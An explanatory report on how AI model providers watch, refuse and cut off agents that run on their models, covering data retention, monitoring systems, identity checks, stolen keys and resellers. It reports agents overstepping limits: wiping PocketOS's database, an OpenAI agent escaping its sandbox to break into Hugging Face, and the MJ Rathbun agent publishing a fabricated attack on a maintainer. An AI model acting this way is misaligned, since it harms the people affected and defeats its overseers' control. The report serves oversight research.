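# How AI providers monitor and stop agents that run on their models, and how well it works

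## How an AI agent depends on a model provider

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. Most agents send each step of their work over the internet to a provider, a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it. The provider can read what the agent sends, refuse to answer, close the account the agent uses, or withdraw the model from all users. This gives providers some power over agents that others build and run.

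A few companies hold most of that power. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. A safeguard that all three companies adopt therefore reaches most of the market, and a mistake or outage at any one of them can affect many agents.

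### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the exchange between agent and provider with the example of Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Suppose the user asks Codex to add a diagram of a program's structure to the project's documentation.

Codex first assembles a request. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use (one of them runs commands on the computer), a note on which folders and network connections are open, and the user's message. Codex sends the request through the provider's API, the interface through which a customer's software reaches the model, along with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to the provider. The model replies with a short piece of structured text that names the command tool and a command to run, here one that displays the existing documentation file.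 Codex runs the command, then sends a second request containing everything in the first one plus the model's reply and the contents of the file. The next reply may contain a command to edit the file, in which case Codex makes the edit and reports the result in a third request. The loop ends when a reply contains a closing message for the user and no further command.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the same cycle and says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces text, and other software carries out the actions specified in that text.

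This gives the provider a new decision to make at every step. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is the work between a user's message and the agent's closing reply. An agent that makes 200 calls one after another has to send the provider about 200 requests, and it can't continue without a reply. Each request normally includes the earlier commands and their results, so a provider that missed something at step 3 gets another look at it at step 40. However, Codex replaces this history with a shorter version once it approaches the maximum amount of text the model can take in.

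Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes how a refusal can interrupt a task. A classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or reply is harmful, checks the text while the model is still producing it. If it detects a violation, it cuts the reply short, and the API returns the word "refusal" with a category such as cyber harm. Resending the same conversation leads to more refusals. The customer can program its software to give up, tell the user, or try a different model, and Anthropic recommends an automatic retry on another Claude model. Because the API returns a refusal as a successful response, a customer who watches only for errors will not notice it.

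### Where the provider's reach ends

A provider sees only what crosses its API. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis of accountability on this limit, which means the provider can't see the agent's tools, its outside actions or the computer it runs on. The provider can't control them either. When it closes an account, the agent gets no more instructions from that model, but the program stays on the operator's machine, along with its files, passwords and earlier work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on office computers, notes that agents install packages and write and schedule scripts. An ordinary script of this kind can keep running without a model.

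Agents sometimes take actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. The typical case was an email to a customer. The figure is uncertain because Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not tell whether the customer's software had carried out the actions Claude ordered, such as a financial trade.

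A provider may have only a brief chance to stop an agent, as the loss of a company's database in April 2026 shows. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and wiped the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that PocketOS kept its data with an infrastructure company, Railway, whose API let a single call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation. Anthropic's last chance to prevent the loss was the model's reply containing the deletion. After that, only Cursor's software or Railway could have stopped it, and PocketOS had to rebuild what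 it could by hand.

When the provider also runs the tools, it can block an agent's actions as well as the model's output. Anthropic runs web searches and some code execution on its own servers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works inside a hosted virtual computer. These cases are the exception, and according to Anthropic's developer guide, the vast majority of tool use happens on the customer's side.

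### The parties

Suppose a shopper writes to a furniture chain's online assistant about a late delivery. The shopper is the end user. The chain is the operator, the party that starts an agent and tells it what to do, because it wrote the assistant's instructions and allowed it to issue refunds. The chain bought the assistant from a software firm, which is the customer because it holds the account through which requests reach the model. The provider is the company that developed the model, such as Anthropic. The software firm buys access to the model through a cloud host, such as Amazon, which resells it on its own platform.

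One party often holds several of the roles. A programmer who uses Codex on a personal account is the customer, operator and end user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that companies often hold several roles too, as when a cloud company also trains models and distributes applications.

When separate parties fill these roles, each knows only part of how the agent works. If the furniture assistant begins to harass people, the provider may find the offending text in its traffic, but the account belongs to the software firm, and closing it would also cut off the firm's other customers, which may include hundreds of shops. The furniture chain knows its own instructions but can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found the same split in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to assemble agents from templates on top of OpenAI's models. Neither HubSpot nor the business fully controls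 or sees what the other contributes. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the same point about customer-service chatbots in general. Some of the people an agent affects have no role in this chain of parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls them recipients, and concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act expects robust oversight from system providers, the companies that build products on a model, but leaves them without much of the information they would need. For the companies behind the most powerful models, the Act and its accompanying code of practice contain few requirements specific to agents, and the code does not discuss emergency stops at the level of the model. So although these companies have a chance to refuse at every step an agent takes, they have little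 legal duty to do so for agents in particular.

### Hosted and open-weight models

None of these controls work unless someone other than the agent's operator runs the model. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Its developer does not receive the requests sent to downloaded copies, so it cannot read or refuse them, and it cannot recall the copies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, add that users can modify such models without the developer's oversight, and that a little further training can undo many of their built-in protections. In November 2025, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap was narrowing.

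An open-weight model can still be supervised if a company hosts it. Many operators rent one from a hosting company such as Fireworks AI rather than buy the hardware. Chocron and colleagues count these as hosted models because each call still passes through a company and belongs to an account. The host can monitor calls and refuse them, even though the model's developer can't. No outside company can do either when the model runs on the operator's own machine, and Canale and Soulis note that such a model produces no outside traffic.

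Users can switch between these arrangements easily. Canale and Soulis report that most agents let the user change the route to a model with a single setting. Codex can work with any service that offers the same interface, and nine of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among providers. A refusal by one company therefore may not stop an agent, because the user may be able to switch to another provider or, as discussed later, to an open-weight model.

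The argument for keeping models behind an API predates today's agents. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and argued that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Once a developer releases the model file, it cannot revoke the file or stop recipients from sharing it. Partial releases also fail. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT once released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either could not run it or had to search online for a replacement. Over an API, the developer can set rules, monitor use, block violators and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

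Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered through an API since 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into safe, prohibited and judged case by case, and it tried to keep customers from building even an open-ended chatbot. Shevlane raises the objection that this control concentrates power in companies with commercial interests. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone a copy of a model lets each person use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. The second reply is stronger than the first, because outside rules would answer the objection but the European ones are still limited for agents.

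A provider can still refuse requests and revoke access as Shevlane described, but agents make it much harder to judge what a model is being used to do. With GPT-3, the feared harm was a flood of fake news articles, so the harmful thing was the text the provider itself produced. An agent's model produces an instruction, and the harm happens on a computer elsewhere.

### Two kinds of harm

Some people use agents to do damage, which Bengio and colleagues call misuse. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

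Other agents do damage that their operators never asked for, as happened at PocketOS. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to reduce customer cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. In a real and more serious case in 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack to it, and the companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

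Harm is harder to class as intentional or unintentional when an outsider plants instructions on a web page and an agent that reads the page starts leaking its operator's data. The outsider intends the harm, but the operator doesn't. Chocron and colleagues class it as unintentional, which makes sense for their purpose because an investigator needs to know whether the operator is hiding.

Whether an operator is honest or malicious matters to a provider for the same reason. An honest operator doesn't hide the evidence and will usually welcome a warning, while a malicious one may disguise the requests and go elsewhere after a suspension. But accidents are not always easier to catch. The purpose of a break-in may be clear from a request for help with it, whereas the command that destroyed PocketOS's data was of a kind programmers ask for every day, and was disastrous only because of where the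 backups were.

For either kind of harm, the value of oversight depends on whether the provider can see the harm, act in time and change the outcome. Anthropic can examine single tool calls, but in February 2026 it had no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, and what it stores depends on the customer's contract. PocketOS lost everything in nine seconds, and the median turn in Claude Code that winter lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves time for an automated check but hardly any for a human one. The longest turns ran past 45 minutes. Even if the provider acts in time, it may not change the outcome if the operator can switch to another model by changing one setting.

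## What a provider can see of its customers' agents

A provider can act against a harmful agent only if it notices the harm, and nearly everything it can see comes from requests to its API. These requests reveal more or less depending on how the customer built the agent. The customer's contract determines how long the provider may keep the requests and whether its staff may read them. In 2026, AI companies and some of their largest customers disputed these contract terms.

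### Inside a request

A request normally contains the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the history of its work, as with Codex. That history can include source code and error messages, or screenshots if the agent operates a desktop computer. The provider usually also has a name, an email address and billing details for the account that the API key belongs to.

Read together, an agent's instructions, commands and tool results can show what it is for. A command that lists a server's open connections is routine for an administrator, but it suggests an attack if the agent's instructions name a company to break into and an earlier tool result contains that company's passwords.

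The provider knows much less about what happens after it replies, because most tools run on the customer's systems. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a guide for developers, even the agent's long-term memory is kept in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic learns the result of a command only if the customer's software includes it in a later request, and Anthropic can't check whether that result is true.

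The provider also can't see work that the agent sends to other models. An agent might plan a job with Claude, write the code with GPT and sort the results with a small model on the operator's machine. Anthropic would see the plan and OpenAI the code, but neither would see the whole job.

The provider often can't tell who the end user is, either. When a shopper complains to the furniture chain's assistant, the complaint reaches the provider under the software firm's account. Anthropic lets customers submit profiles of their own users, but it relies on the customers to do so.

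A provider can see the most when it runs the agent as well as the model. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a transcript of every session until the customer deletes it, unless the customer chooses a self-hosted version and stores the transcripts itself. Anthropic's tool for running code on its own servers can keep data for up to 30 days.

### Buying through a cloud host

Many businesses buy their models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and have no direct contract with the developer. In that case, the cloud host, the developer or both might monitor the traffic, and it is hard to tell which from the product's name.

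Amazon's cloud offers Claude in two ways. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the customer's data under the same rules as on its own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the data, and stored conversations stay within Amazon's environment. Google Cloud also has an Anthropic-managed version and a Google-managed one. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for models, Anthropic handles the data. Two businesses can therefore send identical requests to the same model but have their records held by different companies. If someone misused Claude through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Anthropic would each have records of only part of the misuse.

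Microsoft's documentation, as of about 2025, describes how the company monitors Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Classifiers first rate the severity of any harmful text in requests and replies. A second system then looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often the classifiers flag text and whether repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) suggest that the customer is acting on purpose. Microsoft may sample the flagged text for review, and by default another AI model does the review and stores nothing.

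Human reviewers read the text only when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. They are authorised Microsoft employees who work from secured computers and need a manager's approval for access. For services that run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Microsoft exempts customers with highly sensitive data from human review if they apply and meet extra eligibility criteria. It calls this modified abuse monitoring and warns that detection may be less accurate, though it doesn't say by how much. Some misuse is apparently hard to confirm unless a person reads the text, and the customers who most want an exemption handle the kind of data where a mistake does more harm.

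### Thirty days of records

Under zero data retention, a common term in contracts with banks, hospitals and law firms, the provider does not store a customer's requests and replies. It can still run classifiers on the text while the model processes it, but it cannot compare today's request with last week's, because last week's was not stored.

Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. It may also keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. The arrangement doesn't cover some features that need to store data, such as batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days. The API generally doesn't block customers from using these features, so a business can use one without noticing that its privacy terms don't cover it.

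On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. *Covered Models*, its new policy, required data from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and was generally available, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Customers could keep using older models under their existing terms. They could also turn on storage for a single workspace (a subdivision of their account) and leave the others unchanged. The API rejected requests to Fable 5 from workspaces without storage. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

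Anthropic's reason was that a system can detect some misuse only by examining many requests together. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, whose individual steps may look innocent. The company later added stolen credentials as another example. A thief who uses a bank's API key looks like the bank's own staff until someone compares the thief's requests with the bank's usual ones.

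Anthropic also kept its staff from reading the records by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system logged each access in an entry they could not alter. Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

Anthropic has a similar rule for its cybersecurity verification programme, which is open to defenders and to "red teams", who test systems by attacking them. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except for internal use by organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Asking for a better view of customers who want to do the riskiest work is easier to defend than asking for it from everybody.

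Many businesses found these protections inadequate. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storage would breach privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, since the GDPR restricts the storage of personal data but does not forbid it. Anthropic reported more specific objections. A company that adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not cleared to read them.

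According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these businesses generally accepted the case for monitoring and wanted their own people to do the reviewing. That may well be true of banks, which already monitor their employees. But Anthropic was announcing a product that met this demand, so it had little reason to say much about customers who opposed any monitoring.

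### Monitoring without reading

OpenAI was first to announce an alternative, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the customer's requests and replies stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, which was still in development, OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both, automated systems search related interactions for signs of trouble, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop.

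When the system finds something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the underlying text. As an exception to the privacy promise, OpenAI keeps flagged images for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

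Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) about two weeks later, after consulting more than 100 customers. EFS stores each customer's records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), they can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The system writes up each finding as a "Safety Case", which contains none of the original text, and the customer's security team investigates it.

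Suppose a criminal steals a bank's API key and spends a week using it to build attack tools, in steps that each look harmless. Under ordinary zero data retention, the provider judges each request alone and may flag none of them. With EFS, the monitoring system can examine the whole week, and the bank's security team receives a case and can cancel the key. With Private Safety Processing, the bank still receives an alert, but OpenAI also learns that serious cyber misuse has probably taken place and can suspend the account without waiting for the bank.

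This difference matters most when the customer is slow, careless or itself responsible for the harm. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". It does not explain whether it also receives any signal from this monitoring, or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious case. Anthropic's checks on single requests still apply. But its whole reason for storing data was to find patterns that no single request reveals, and the customer is now the first to be told about them.

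That may be an acceptable risk for a large bank. Stolen keys and misbehaving agents are more likely there than a criminal conspiracy by the bank, which has good reason to stop them and a security department to do it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to provide their own staff to handle alerts, which may be harder for a smaller firm.

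Both companies also give up the ability to have their own reviewers read the text, which Microsoft's warning suggests is valuable. Anthropic concedes that people help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. With EFS, the customer does that work, and Anthropic does not use the stored data to train its classifiers. A false alarm at one bank therefore won't improve the system for other banks unless that bank chooses to report it.

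Neither company explains how far its system can link activity across customers. Anthropic had justified storing records partly by the need to trace misuse that runs through several accounts. If each customer's records are stored separately under their own encryption keys, a system might link the accounts within one business but miss an attacker using API keys stolen from five businesses. The announcements also don't cover what happens if a customer deletes its records early or withdraws the monitoring system's access, and they include no figures for how much misuse the systems catch or how often they raise false alarms.

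Outsiders had little means of checking the privacy promises either. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that, until OpenAI published its technical paper, nobody else could test its claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. Anthropic's documentation allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention, with no stated exception for EFS. But Pogorelec reports Anthropic's assurance that it retains no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage.

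The autumn rollout is partly complete. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon's Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays inside its environment, so Anthropic has less direct access to the traffic. Customers using EFS cannot submit new batch processing jobs or use Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs the type of agent that Anthropic could otherwise observe most fully.

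OpenAI had planned to begin its own rollout and publish the technical paper in September. Whether it kept to that date is unclear.

In September Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Everyone else must still accept 30 days of storage, and this rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. As a result, large regulated businesses can keep their records from Anthropic's staff, but a start-up that wants the same model usually can't. CX Today overstated the change in a headline announcing that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement.

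### Claude in classified systems

Military customers can prevent a provider from seeing or controlling how they use its model. In court filings from March and April 2026, Anthropic stated that it can neither see how the Pentagon uses Claude in classified systems nor switch the model off there. It has no live view of requests and no stored record of them, and it can't refuse a request or close an account from outside.

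Anthropic made these statements to defend itself. Its contracts with the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

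The government was partly concerned that a supplier that objected to a military operation might sabotage software the military relied on. Anthropic's lack of access to classified networks is a good reason to doubt that it could disable Claude during an operation. It is a weaker reason to rule out tampering before delivery, because Anthropic trains every version of the model and a customer can't fully inspect the result.

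The government's supporters also had an argument that doesn't depend on a hidden switch. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty merely by reserving control over lawful military uses. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the label. If so, what Anthropic can see or switch off matters little. But the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the decision, and the government later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work, which counts against the fear of sabotage.

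The filings also show that Anthropic could not have policed the ban on mass surveillance that it risked its military business to keep in its contract. A provider that can't see the traffic can't check for itself whether a customer is respecting such a ban. It has to rely on the customer's word and on whatever refusals it trained into the model beforehand.

The courts have so far disagreed. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, so the company had to challenge them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin set one aside on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems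 posed a national-security risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court had earlier declined to override the department's judgement during an active military conflict, and had described the harm to Anthropic as financial and fairly contained.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases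 since 2018.

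## Finding out who is running an agent

A provider that can read all of an agent's requests may still not know who is responsible for them. It knows which account the agent uses and has to work out who is behind that account. Someone harmed by the agent can see what it did, but doesn't know which company's model it runs on or who holds the account.

### What an account reveals

Customers can easily fake the email address and billing details on an account, as well as the location suggested by their internet address. Okta, a company that sells login software, studied an AI video service whose free trial drew more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, some using disposable email addresses. Fraudsters can also route their traffic through ordinary home connections, and a provider that blocks those may lose real customers. Payment details help only if the card belongs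 to the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of investigations, describes networks of accounts opened with stolen cards and false identities.

Such signals are better for linking accounts or websites to each other than for identifying who runs them. Anthropic used shared hosting to connect about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account, and traced them to a French advertising agency. In another case, it identified two members of a hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and found that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this, but the details probably came from their conversations, since sign-up information wouldn't include a job interview. If so, a provider that doesn't store conversations loses one of its better ways to identify people.

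### Identity documents

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may check users' identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine monitoring. It can also require a check when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from a country it doesn't serve. It bans accounts that fail.

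OpenAI had started verifying organisations a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that verification unlocked advanced models and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may also consult business registers and tax records. An applicant who fails keeps their existing access. OpenAI therefore uses documents mainly to control who gets additional models and features, whereas Anthropic also uses them to decide whether a suspicious customer can keep access.

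Anthropic applied its identity checks to consumers first. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that a privacy policy effective from 8 July covered the Free, Pro and Max plans. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (ypyl, 2026) added that the changes did not apply to corporate or API customers. That would have excluded the accounts businesses use to run agents. By August, however, Anthropic was also asking organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, according to its help page.

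Some users objected as soon as the checks began, and Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quoted one who wrote, "We are living in 1984." Persona collects measurements of users' faces, which users can't change if the data leaks. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about sensitive identity data accumulating with a few vendors. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or copy the images to its own systems, but this doesn't remove the risk of a breach at Persona.

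Checking identity documents may also fail to stop determined criminals. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report used automation to pass identity checks on exchange and marketplace sites, then stored the verified accounts for later use. Even a genuine document identifies only the person who presented it, not the end users whose requests come through the account.

### End-user identifiers

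To solve that problem, some providers ask customers to label each request with an identifier for the user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. OpenAI can then tell that one user sent 40 suspicious requests without learning the user's name. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it can block that identifier without blocking the customer's other users.

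Customers have a good reason to send these codes. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that doesn't send them may temporarily lose access for its whole organisation when one user's activity looks suspicious. But OpenAI doesn't require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes them optional.

The customer creates the codes, so a dishonest one can invent as many users as it likes. Even an honest customer may know little about the people who use its product. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* suggests sending a code for the session, but a returning visitor would then get a new code. A blocked user may also open a new account with the customer, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual code, so a mistaken block is hard to put right.

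The user code can also get lost between the user and the provider. Many developers buy access through routers, services that pass requests on to several providers. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that requests without a user code share a single identity for the whole account, so one person's violation can affect everyone who uses it.

It can also be difficult to tell who is running an agent because several people may give it instructions. *SudoBench* (2026) examined OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and found that it doesn't give the model a stable identifier for the sender of a message. If five colleagues share an OpenClaw agent in a chat group, the software can reserve certain tools for its owner, but the model receives the same identity information whoever is writing, so a provider reading the request couldn't reliably tell which colleague had ordered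 a harmful action. OpenClaw's maintainers knew about this and decided not to change it because they designed the software as a personal assistant for one trusted operator.

### Stolen keys

Sign-up checks and identity documents tell a provider who owns an account, but anyone with a copy of the account's API key can use it. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, according to Anthropic. The hacker found keys that companies had exposed in public software and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. The hacker also built a search engine that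 let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

A second case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They took AI keys from several of the companies they broke into, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an earlier attack on a non-profit. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never got into its own.

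Suppose the stolen key belongs to the software firm that built the furniture chain's assistant. The provider receives a valid key from a registered business that has paid its bills for two years and whose director has shown a passport. An investigator who traces the account will find the victim. As with the bank's stolen key, the provider can detect the thief only through a change in behaviour, such as requests from a new location, a jump in volume or an unfamiliar kind of work. An attack on a government server would stand out among complaints about late deliveries, but it might look normal if the key came from a cybersecurity company whose staff probe servers all day.

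Closing the account stops the thief, but it also cuts off the firm and all the shops it supplies. Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage, although every product that used the key fails until the firm installs a new one. The thief may then steal the new key too. Anthropic describes malicious software that kept collecting new logins from victims' computers after the victims had reset the old ones, so the firm has to secure its own systems before a new key is safe.

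Leaving the account open is expensive too. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Kirk's team at Okta also examined one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It held dozens of working API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in to a website. Someone who copies a session token can use the account without a password.

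Customers can reduce the damage by capping spending on each key and accepting the key only from known internet addresses. Okta also wants providers to replace permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly, and it sells software for this. A token that lasts an hour couldn't support a month-long campaign. But the customer's software still needs a longer-lasting secret to request new tokens, and a thief who steals that secret can keep requesting them.

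### Resellers

A reseller network passes other people's requests to a provider through accounts registered under its own name, false names or stolen ones. Its buyers may want a discount, access from a country the provider doesn't serve, or anonymity. Okta found services advertising 70% to 90% off official subscription prices. One had 872 active users, took payment in cryptocurrency and used a pool of accounts funded by free credits from cloud companies.

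The provider sees the pooled accounts as its customers. One buyer's requests may be spread over several accounts, and one account may carry requests from several unrelated buyers. A provider that tries to reconstruct what one agent is doing can therefore miss part of its activity or attribute another buyer's activity to it. The reseller can read every request it forwards, but it has little reason to help an investigator and may not know its buyers' names.

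One group that sold supposedly cheap access to Claude sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Anthropic tries to trace a network's accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It does this partly because companies also use such networks to train their own models on Claude's output. Okta argues that passkeys, which are logins tied to a physical device, would make mass registration too expensive. It has seen no passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but it concedes that they wouldn't stop a determined individual.

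### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The project requires a human who understands any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a post on its blog, dated 11 February, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

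*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of four posts under that title, describes how the agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the web for his personal information, and wrote that he was insecure and afraid of competition. The agent presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. In his second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

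Anyone could see that MJ Rathbun was probably an OpenClaw agent. Willison (2026) noticed the crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on its profile, which are common among OpenClaw users. *Morning Later* (Rathbun, 2026), a 12 February post on the agent's blog, complained that several projects had flagged it as an OpenClaw agent. There was no way to see who was running it, because OpenClaw needs no registration and the agent had its own accounts.

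Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The data in his third post showed the agent working continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. The unbroken activity suggested that software was doing the work, but revealed little about the operator. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows that an OpenClaw agent leaves traces of its configured identity, memory, messages and actions, but an investigator needs access to the operator's computer to use most of them.

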